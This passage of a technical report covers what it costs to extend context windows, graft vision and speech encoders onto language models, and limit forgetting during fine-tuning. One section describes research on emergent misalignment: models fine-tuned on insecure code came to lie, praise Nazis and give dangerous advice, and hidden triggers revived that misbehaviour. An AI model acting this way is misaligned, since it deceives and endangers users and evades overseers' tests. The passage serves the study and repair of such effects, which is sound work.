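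For Llama 2 7B, DroPE's extra training took 20 billion tokens, or about 2,800 dollars by the formula. The resulting model averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, compared with 20.0 for the original and 21.9 for the better of two rescaling methods. All these scores are low, and the comparison favours DroPE because the rescaled models had no further training. LongRoPE2 used half as many tokens, but its long passages cost more per token.

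Rescaling may have a limit. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that the fast hands, which distinguish neighbouring tokens, also add noise to scores at long distances. For the query "country", a nearby "France" might score higher than "chair", but changing only the distance could reverse the order. Weakening the fast hands reduces such reversals but makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison must have at least one of these problems.

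That proof covers one comparison in one part of one layer. A model makes many comparisons in parallel, so the proof doesn't give a maximum window for the whole model. Wu and colleagues also improved existing models by adjusting the fast hands without training. Accuracy rose by up to 25 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though that was the best result among many tasks.

### Accepting a long input and using it

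A model can accept a long input without making use of it. Gelberg and colleagues used YaRN to double the input length without any training. Perplexity stayed low, but the model did about as well as one whose input had been cut to the original length, and it couldn't retrieve information from far back. Most words are predictable from the last few paragraphs, so ignoring earlier text barely affects perplexity, which is averaged over all words. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found the same pattern in models whose RoPE base was too small.

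Tests of long inputs therefore require the model to use distant text. One of these, RULER, has 13 artificial tasks, such as finding inserted sentences or listing the most common words. *LongRoPE2* reports these average scores for versions of Llama 3 8B, all with the same 10 billion tokens of extra training.

| Method | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 91.9 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 49.4 |
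| Raised base | 94.4 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 73.2 |
| LongRoPE2 | 94.6 | 90.5 | 85.6 | 82.0 |

All three models accept 128,000 tokens, but the YaRN version's score falls by nearly half by that length. Shang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and YaRN's score depended heavily on its settings. When they changed which of the position encoding's rotation frequencies YaRN lowered, its score at 128,000 tokens rose to 71.5.

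An average can also hide failure on one task. At 128,000 tokens, the LongRoPE2 model found a single inserted sentence almost every time, but its score for listing the most common words had fallen from 98.5% to 9%. Such a model might find one clause in a long contract but fail to count how often each supplier appears.

Commercial developers advertise much longer windows. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accept a million tokens. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens and averaged each model's results over all lengths up to a limit. Raising that limit from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Opus 4.6's score fell the least, by 8.5%, and the score of one version of GLM-4.7 fell by 60.5%. Some of the decline may come from models with shorter windows,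 because the test cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model.

The losses varied by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept a score of 98 at learning from examples in its input, but its retrieval score fell from 85 on lengths up to 128,000 tokens to 50 over the full range. Those shorter lengths make up only about an eighth of the range, so its retrieval score must have averaged about 45 beyond 128,000 tokens.

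*LongBench Pro* (2026) found an even larger gap between claims and results. MiniMax-Text-01 is advertised with a 4-million-token window but scored 45, below most models with 128,000-token windows. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from new material and apply it, most models solved 25 to 35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of material and 5 to 10% with more than 32,000. Longer material also tends to be harder to learn from, so not all of that drop is due to length.

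### Memory and serving costs

The software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The values are the numbers that attention passes on. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores 1,024 numbers for a token's keys and 1,024 for its values. At 2 bytes per number, that is 131,072 bytes per token.

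A full window of 131,072 tokens therefore takes about 17 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the model's weights. With the weights loaded, an 80-gigabyte H100 has room for about 59 conversations of 8,192 tokens but only three that fill the full window. A million tokens would take 131 gigabytes, more than the H100 can hold.

Reading a longer input also costs more. Processing 131,072 tokens takes about 2 cents of computing, roughly 80 times as much as the 5,000-token article in the earlier retrieval example, although the text is only 26 times as long. The provider can reuse the cache for further questions about the same document, but has to store it in the meantime. The model also produces each word of the answer more slowly, because the processor has to read the whole cache as well as the weights.

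YaRN adds nothing to these requirements, since it changes only the angles. LongRoPE2 adds a delay when a conversation outgrows the original window, because the rotation speeds change and the software has to recompute the cache. Neither method shrinks the cache, but storing it at lower precision does, with some risk to accuracy. Some newer models replace most of their attention layers with layers that store a fixed amount of information however long the text is, but converting an existing model to that design takes far more than changing the angles.

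## What does it take to add vision and audio?

A downstream actor can make a text-only model understand speech for less than 100 dollars of computing, or answer questions about pictures for a few hundred. In 2025, matching a strong open vision model cost about 16,000 dollars. These costs are low because the two expensive parts, the language model and a network that recognises images or sounds, already exist. The resulting models often miss fine visual detail and can get worse at text. Teaching a model to produce images or speech is harder than teaching it to accept them as input.

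### Encoder, connector and language model

The standard method is a graft with three parts. An encoder is a separately trained network that turns an image or a recording into lists of numbers, or vectors. A connector, which is much smaller, converts those vectors to the size that the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes the converted vectors as if they were part of the prompt. *SVIT* (2023) writes the whole system as

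response = LM([C(E(image)), instruction])

where E is the encoder, C is the connector, LM is the language model, and the square brackets join two lists of vectors into one.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built a well-known graft called LLaVA-1.5. They connected CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, to Vicuna, a chat version of Llama. CLIP divides a picture into square patches 14 pixels wide. In the version with 7 billion parameters, one picture passes through the system at these sizes:

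| Step | Size |
|---|---|
| Picture | 336 × 336 pixels × 3 colours |
| Patches | 576 patches × 588 numbers |
| Encoder output | 576 vectors × 1,024 numbers |
| After the connector's first layer | 576 vectors × 4,096 numbers |
| After its second layer | 576 vectors × 4,096 numbers |
| Joined to a 40-token question | 616 vectors × 4,096 numbers |

The encoder also outputs a vector for the whole picture. LLaVA's published code drops this vector, but *Semantic Equitable Clustering* (2024) includes it in its count of 577.

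The connector treats each patch's vector x separately:

output = W₂ × g(W₁ × x + b₁) + b₂

The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. The first layer has 1,024 × 4,096 weights and 4,096 constants, or 4,198,400 parameters. The second has 4,096 × 4,096 weights and 4,096 constants, or 16,781,312 parameters. Together they have about 21 million parameters, or 0.3% as many as the language model.

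Pictures use up the context window quickly. Seven would leave room for only 64 tokens of text in a 4,096-token window. Some later connectors therefore merge each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 558,000 captioned pictures. The loss counts only the caption's tokens, as it counted only the model's own words in the tool-use example. The connector starts with random weights, so its first outputs are noise, and updating the other parts at the same time could damage what they have already learned. *FireRedAudio* (2026), which describes a speech model trained in a similar order, gives this reason for training the connector alone at first.

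In the second stage, the researchers trained the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about pictures. Some of these were conversations that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from human-written captions and lists of object locations in each picture.

The two stages took about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100s, or 208 processor-hours. This costs about 420 dollars at the 2 dollars per A100-hour assumed earlier. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 78.5% on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs. Alibaba's Qwen-VL scored 78.8% after pretraining on 1.4 billion image-text pairs. Qwen-VL was better at reading text in pictures, scoring 63.8% against 58.2% on TextVQA.

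Liu and colleagues also found that they could randomly discard up to three-quarters of their training data without significantly hurting performance. Some of the gains came just from specifying the answer format. In an early version, adding one sentence that asked for a single word or phrase raised the score on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 1,197 to 1,324.

### Why a simple mapping works

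Such a small connector can succeed only if the encoder and the language model already organise concepts in similar ways. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested this with a connector that was just a single matrix. They froze several image encoders and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained only the matrix, using an image-captioning task.

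A matrix applies the same rotation and stretching to every vector. Suppose an encoder describes animals by size and furriness, with a squirrel at (1, 9) and a horse at (8, 3). If the language model puts furriness first and doubles the size value, one matrix will convert the squirrel to (9, 2) and the horse to (3, 16). The same matrix will also convert animals it was not trained on. If the encoder and the language model arranged animals in unrelated ways, no single matrix would work for every animal.

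With CLIP as the encoder, training only the matrix gave a score of 43.9 on a captioning test that measures overlap with human captions. Also training the encoder and adding adapters to the language model gave 38.7. On photographs of animals, captions named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with an encoder trained on category labels, and 13% with BEIT, an encoder trained on images alone. BEIT's wrong answers were usually similar animals, so it had apparently learned what animals look like but not how people sort them into named kinds.

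The matrix helped less with answering questions about pictures. Given four worked examples, the system with CLIP answered 40.3% correctly, compared with 37.0% for GPT-J without the picture. Merullo and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a linear map can convey roughly what is in a picture to a language model, but weaker evidence that it is enough for reasoning about the picture.

### A newer vision graft

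*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) reports a much stronger combined model, which cost $16,000 to train. Its developers connected Alibaba's Qwen3 to their own vision encoder, RICE-ViT. Between the usual two training stages, they added one that trained all the weights on 85 million captioned images. The last stage used 22 million instruction examples and an existing public dataset.

The version with 8 billion parameters beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 tests, mostly by small margins. It averaged 74.2 against 72.2 on general questions about pictures, and 85.0 against 84.4 on charts and documents. Some of that lead may come from Qwen3, which is newer than the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL.

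The middle stage ran for 3.7 days on 128 A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. That is about 11,400 processor-hours, so the budget could cover it only at 1.40 dollars an hour or less. At 2 dollars an hour, this stage alone would cost about 22,700 dollars.

The paper describes the model as built "entirely from scratch", but the budget covers only the training that joined the image encoder to Qwen3. Alibaba had already paid to pretrain Qwen3, and the encoder had been trained on 450 million images. Another model wrote the captions for the 85 million pictures. At 100 tokens per caption and $5 per million tokens, those captions would cost about $42,500, more than twice the training budget.

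### A speech graft

Fixie AI's *Ultravox* adds speech input to open-weight models. Version 0.4 connects Llama 3.1 8B to the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. Fixie AI froze both and trained only the connector. Training took two to three hours on eight H100s, which amounts to 64 to 96 dollars of compute.

The training data came from collections of recordings with transcripts, according to the model card on FriendliAI's website. Llama read each transcript and wrote a continuation. The connector then learned to make Llama predict the same continuation from the recording as from the transcript. For each token of the continuation, this kind of training minimises

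sum over possible tokens of p(token | transcript) × log[p(token | transcript) / p(token | recording)]

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Llama already knows how to answer questions, so the connector only has to make speech equivalent to text. This also limits what it learns. A transcript doesn't record whether the speaker sounded angry, so the training gives the connector no reward for passing that on. Fixie AI lists timing and emotion as things the model should understand in future.

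*AzeroS* (2026) warns that adding instructions to the training examples may teach a model to guess the answer from the instruction and ignore the recording.

Other projects used far more compute and data. Training the 8-billion-parameter version of Ultravox 0.5 took about 100 hours on eight H100s, or about $3,200. *ALARM* (2026) used 6 million examples from 19,000 hours of speech, music and other sounds. *FireRedAudio* used 180 billion tokens for the connector stage alone, which would cost about $19,000 with a frozen 8-billion-parameter language model. These figures exclude the cost of training the encoders. Whisper, for example, was trained on 680,000 hours of labelled speech, according to *Qwen vs. Gemma Integration with Whisper* (2025).

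Each connector is trained for one language model, and switching to a different model means training the connector again. But Fixie AI says the connector still works after someone fine-tunes the language model. A downstream actor could therefore add speech first and change the model's tone or knowledge later.

### Missed detail

No connector can restore detail that the encoder has discarded. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found pairs of pictures that look clearly different but have nearly the same CLIP vector. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was above 0.95 with CLIP and below 0.6 with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions.

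A better encoder helps most with small details. In tests with the same language model, *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* raised RICE-ViT's input from 336 to 560 pixels across, which increased the number of patches from 576 to 1,600. The average on tests of reading text in pictures rose from 56.2 to 61.1, while the average on other tests rose only from 70.5 to 70.8. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly found that stronger encoders made models better at telling similar categories apart but had little effect on general tests.

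In many failures, though, the language model receives the detail but doesn't use it. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) trained probes to identify objects in photographs from the numbers at each point in the system. For InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, probes were about 98% accurate on the encoder's output and 99% on the connector's, but the model's written answers were only 70% accurate. The older BLIP-2's were 38% accurate. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the probes were trained on this exact task. But the encoder's output often lacked information about how objects were arranged.

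According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models do well when they can name what they see and badly when they have to compare shapes or faces that have no name. Fine-tuning on such comparisons improved performance, even on things without names. This suggests that models have learned to rely on names and that more training can correct this reliance. *VIVAS* (2026) attributes the problem to training that rewards only text, since a rough impression of a picture is enough to write most captions.

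### Keeping the model's text ability

Training the language model on pictures or sound can weaken its original abilities, a form of the forgetting that fine-tuning often causes. Llama 3 and Mistral did worse on most text tests after visual instruction training, especially on grade-school mathematics and science questions, according to *Locate-then-Merge* (2025). Restoring the original language weights made the models much worse at vision.

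Freezing the language model avoids the problem, because the model behaves exactly as before when it gets no picture or recording. But the added vision or audio part can influence the model only through its input. *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* (2026) found that this design had high error rates on tasks other than transcription. The paper's own design gives the audio part more control over the frozen model and came close to the results of full fine-tuning, with no loss on text.

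### The same question as sound or picture

Models tend to reason worse when a question arrives in a form other than text. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) found that voice models scored an average of 40.4 percentage points lower than text models, with the largest gaps in mathematics. Three open voice models scored below 5% on its reasoning tasks. But the voice and text models were different systems, and a voice model has to start answering quickly, so the form of the question explains only part of the gap.

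Testing the same model on both forms is more informative. MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with pictures, has a version that puts the question inside the picture. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* reports that its 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.4% with the question as text and 25.2% with the question in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell less, from 36.3% to 32.8%, so the size of the loss depends on the training.

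Some spoken tests may not measure listening at all. When *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) replaced the recording but kept the written question in the prompt, the model's score fell only from 57.9% to about 55%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 53.7%.

### Producing images and speech

Adding image or audio output is harder than adding input because a language model can output only text tokens from a fixed list. A model can answer a question about a picture without using most of the picture's detail, but to generate a picture it has to determine every visible detail. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels contains 338,688 numbers, while a caption might contain 20 tokens.

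The easiest way to generate images or speech is to pass the model's text to a separate program that draws or speaks. Ultravox, for example, takes in sound but outputs text, so the speech program has to infer the right tone from the words. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) trained linear layers in both directions between a frozen language model and a frozen image encoder. The language model's output layer produces a vector in the image encoder's space, which can be used to retrieve an existing picture but not to draw a new one.

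Some developers instead convert pictures or sounds into codes and add these to the model's vocabulary. Adding 8,192 codes to a model that uses vectors of 4,096 numbers requires about 67 million new parameters in the input and output tables alone, three times as many as in LLaVA-1.5's connector. The model's layers then have to learn which codes follow which, and a separately trained decoder must turn the codes back into pixels or sound.

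### Grafting or training on everything from the start

Developers can avoid grafting by training a model on text, images and sound together from the start, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models to compare two designs. In late fusion, an image encoder processes the picture before the language model does, as in a graft. Early fusion uses a single matrix instead of an encoder to feed image patches straight into the language model's layers.

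The two designs improved at nearly the same rate. Ten times as much computing lowered the loss by about 11% in both. Early fusion needed smaller models, however. With N as the best number of parameters for a computing budget C, the fitted curves were

early fusion: N ∝ C^0.526
late fusion: N ∝ C^0.636

With 100 times the budget, the best early-fusion model would be about 11 times larger and the best late-fusion model about 19 times larger. The smaller model would be cheaper to run. Most of the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the comparison relied mainly on loss.

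Both designs started from random weights, so this result doesn't test the main advantage of grafting, which is starting from a trained language model, even though it is often read as a case against grafting. In a separate experiment, Shukor and colleagues compared training from scratch with training that started from DCLM-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The model trained from scratch caught up within 100 billion tokens on captions, but needed up to a trillion on plain text and on documents that mix text and images.

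By the formula, training a billion parameters on a trillion tokens costs about 20,000 dollars. DCLM-1B was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, which would cost at least 40,000 dollars. Training on all the data together can therefore be cheaper than training a language model first, for a developer who pays for everything. A downstream actor gets the language model free, and starting from it saves most of the 20,000 dollars. *NaViL* (2025) likewise found that a model trained from scratch needed over ten times as much multimodal data to reach a similar loss.

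The evidence is less settled on whether it helps to pretrain the vision encoder separately. Shukor and colleagues found it hard to match a pretrained CLIP encoder on captions using early fusion. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a total budget worth about $35,000 and found no advantage in pretraining the encoder separately. Spending up to 15% of the budget on it made little difference, and spending more lowered the scores. This result is useful to a developer planning a large run, but not to someone with $420 and 1.2 million examples, because training CLIP took 400 million captioned pictures.

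*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) found that including images from the start of training made models learn text less efficiently for a fixed amount of computing, though more multimodal data could make up for it. The same models were better at spatial reasoning, where the encoders grafted onto many language models are weak.

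## What else changes when one property is changed?

Training a model for one purpose can make it worse in other ways. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless data covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The model complied with about 2% of a set of harmful requests before this training, and with an average of 37% over the course of it.

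### Forgetting and KL divergence

A model's abilities share the same weights, but the training loss measures only how well the model does on the current examples, so further training can weaken earlier abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, even when it is mild.

Nobody can test every ability a model had before. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed a way to predict forgetting from the new task alone, by measuring how far the model's outputs on that task have moved. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

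KL(old, new) = sum over outputs y of p_old(y) × ln[p_old(y) / p_new(y)]

Ultravox's speech training minimised the same quantity. It grows when the new model rarely produces what the old one often did.

Suppose a model writes a date as "3 May" 90% of the time and "May 3" 10% of the time. Fine-tuning on text that uses both forms equally might move the split to 50–50. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the training text uses "May 3" 90% of the time and the model copies that, the divergence is about 1.76. The date is correct every time, so an accuracy test wouldn't show the difference.

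RL that rewards any correct date gives both forms the same reward, so on average it leaves the split at 90–10. If the original model also got some dates wrong, RL would make those answers rarer and keep the correct ones in roughly their old proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL converges on the solution closest to the original model. Their proof measures closeness by the divergence with the old and new models swapped, which also predicted forgetting well in their experiments. Imitation moves the model towards whatever its examples contain, which may be far from the original.

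### How well the prediction held

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, by imitation and by RL, with dozens of settings for each. They then gave the trained models six tests unrelated to the new task. The RL models improved on the new task and scored nearly as well as before on the unrelated tests. The imitation models reached similar scores on the new task, but their scores on the unrelated tests fell much more. In mathematics, even a small improvement from imitation came with a sharp drop on those tests.

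To run many more trials, the researchers used a small image network that could label clothing and classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both imitation and RL. The size of the change to the weights explained 34 to 58%, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%, and the researchers attribute the lower figure to noisy measurements.

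Researchers calculated which correct digit labels would change a network least, then trained it to imitate those labels. It forgot less than the version trained with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that distance from the original model affects forgetting more than the training method does. But this was a toy network, and the ideal examples for a real task are much harder to calculate.

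Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters forget less when trained with RL than with imitation. They attribute this to RL's use of text the model has just written. Models trained by imitation forgot much less when they wrote new training examples at the start of each pass over the data.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, September 2026) casts doubt on that explanation. The researchers trained small models to match the probabilities of larger ones, varying one setting at a time. Average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at five times that rate. Scores depended much less on whether the small model or the large one had written the training text.

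With the right loss function, the low learning rate did not reduce performance on the new task either. Chen and colleagues had found that ordinary imitation at a low rate fell short of its best score, even with more training. The difference may arise because a larger model's full probabilities carry more information than a single written answer. A downstream actor should therefore try a lower learning rate before turning to RL.

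KL divergence measured on the new task can miss changes elsewhere. A model's answers about chemistry could stay almost the same while its poetry changed a lot. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the original model on the new task protects old abilities only when the old and new data are similar enough. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits than imitation did, but the model learned the new task more slowly with RL.

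### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentions. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had security flaws but didn't warn of them. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

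*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that, after training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards as interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they chose in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower a model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The two runs used different random seeds.

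| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

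GPT-4o became more misaligned on all six tests, including by 23.1 percentage points on the deception test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 also became more misaligned.

Smaller models can also show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, but never after training on insecure code.

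Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Models trained on those examples seemed normal, which suggested that the original examples did damage because they implied the assistant was deceiving its users, not because the code was flawed. The control now seems less conclusive because, in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from its training, such as a statement that the task was educational.

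### Villains and erosion

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active, the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

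Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, along with the rest of its behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open-weight models to web pages about villains and domination.

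Another possibility is that fine-tuning weakens the effects of the developer's safety training, a form of the elasticity mentioned earlier. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, alignment declined more in models that started out better aligned, as this would predict. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version when both were trained to imitate bad advice.

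The amount of training also affects misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the harmful examples fell.

### Harmless training data

Most people who fine-tune a released model have no harmful examples in their data, but their training can still weaken the model's safety behaviour. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, an early study of this problem, tested Gemma, Llama and Phi models. Developers' instruction training had made the models less toxic. A small amount of adapter training on ordinary data could change their toxicity significantly, and the toxicity of versions that other people had fine-tuned was hard to predict.

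To find the examples responsible, Bach and colleagues calculated the size of each example's gradient, which indicates how much training on that example changes the weights. The examples with large gradients were mostly questions with terse answers, where the original model would have replied at greater length. Qwen2.5 complied with 18.4% of harmful requests after training on 3,000 high-gradient examples from a general instruction dataset, compared with 5.8% after training on 3,000 from the middle of the gradient range.

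They turned this into a method that keeps only the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The table compares its results on Qwen2.5 with those of other remedies, averaged over the four training stages.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 59.1% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 58.9% |
| Penalty on KL divergence from the original model | 33.5% | 61.0% |
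| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 17.4% | 59.5% |
| Separate adapter directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 55.7% |
| Middle fifth by gradient | 10.2% | 60.9% |

The KL penalty, which *RL's Razor* might suggest trying first, hardly helped, though this may depend on the penalty's strength. Selecting by gradient increased compute by 51%, which would add about a dollar to the two-dollar run described earlier. It worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate fell from 44.2% to 18.3% and varied widely between training stages. Even in the best result for Qwen2.5, the rate was still about five times what it was before training.

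### Repair and prevention

Mixing old data into the new training data is the most direct protection against forgetting, because the training loss then also covers the old abilities. But using equal amounts of old and new data doubles the compute needed, and downstream actors seldom have the developer's post-training data. Ordinary web text can replace part of it. Many researchers have also tried adding general safety examples, according to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025).

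The model can also generate its own training examples, as Chen and colleagues suggest. If one attempt in four is correct and the downstream actor discards the rest, generating and training together take about 2.3 times as much compute as training on ready-made answers. As with RL, this works only for tasks the model can already sometimes do.

Emergent misalignment seems even cheaper to repair. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour declined but stayed above their original levels. At 500 tokens per example, the same training would cost about a cent for an 8-billion-parameter model.

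Stopping training earlier can prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every few steps. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task with no significant misalignment. In the other two, training had to stop when the model had learned 75% and 87% of the task. They couldn't get intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

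A third remedy, inoculation prompting, puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples and removes it after training. The bad behaviour then fits the instruction, so training has less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports much less emergent misalignment, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour it was trained on.

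### Testing the altered model

These repairs can leave misbehaviour that standard questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. Some misbehaviour also remained after further training on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations, and after inoculation prompting, but it appeared only in response to certain prompts.

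The triggers can be harmless topics. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model behaved normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

A developer's safety evaluation covers only the weights it released and the prompts it tried. The developer can't tell from it how someone else's training data will change the model, or which new triggers that data will create. Even testing another model fine-tuned in the same way may not be enough to predict these changes. In Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs of Llama-3.1-70B with the same data and settings, the model became significantly misaligned in one and not in the other.

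Anyone who deploys an altered model therefore needs to test it themselves, at the precision they will use, since rounding the weights brought back refusals in R1 1776. For a basic test, generating three 200-token answers to each of Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 prompts would cost less than a dollar at 5 dollars per million tokens. Grading the answers costs extra, and a full set of tests for dangerous abilities costs far more.

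People who hold the weights can also monitor internal features, much as they can with persona vectors. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Monitoring these features requires a suitable sparse autoencoder, which is expensive to build.

The most useful prompts resemble the training data, because hidden misbehaviour is most likely to appear on those prompts. Whoever fine-tuned the model can write them easily, but someone who downloads the model from a stranger often doesn't know what the training data contained.

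## Why are some properties cheaper to change than others?

In ten hours on one H100, an automated system trained a small model to call functions almost as well as the version its developer had post-trained. In a separate ten-hour run for competition mathematics, it trained the same starting model, which then solved only half as many problems as the developer's version. The gap may arise because training takes little compute when it brings out an ability the model already has. Other possible factors are the amount of information a change requires and a model's tendency to return to the behaviour that dominated its training. Each explanation accounts for only some of the observed differences.

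### Ten hours on one H100

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) is a test in which AI agents post-train a language model without human help. Each agent gets a pretrained model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on an H100, which costs $40 at $4 an hour. The agent finds its own data and writes its own training code. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only those based on Claude also tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage.

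*TrainExplorer* (2026) got higher scores with a team of agents that uses a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time. The table compares its results for Qwen3-4B with those of Alibaba's official post-trained version. The first two score columns are for the pretrained model, first in the benchmark's own format and then with a few worked examples in the prompt.

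| Benchmark | Pretrained | With examples | TrainExplorer | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | 36.6 | 67.7 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 41.9 | 74.4 | 88.8 | 93.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 13.4 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 44.6 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.6 | 52.7 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 3.4 | 19.2 | 56.1 | 86.8 |
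| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 3.3 | 9.0 | 26.7 | 53.3 |

On function calling, TrainExplorer scored one point below Alibaba's official version, while a rival system, AutoTrainess, scored 100. Across all four starting models, TrainExplorer averaged 92, compared with 85 for the official versions. It did much less well on creative writing, where its trained model won 56% of comparisons against Alibaba's official 1.7-billion-parameter model, making it only slightly better than a model less than half its size.

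### A narrow target

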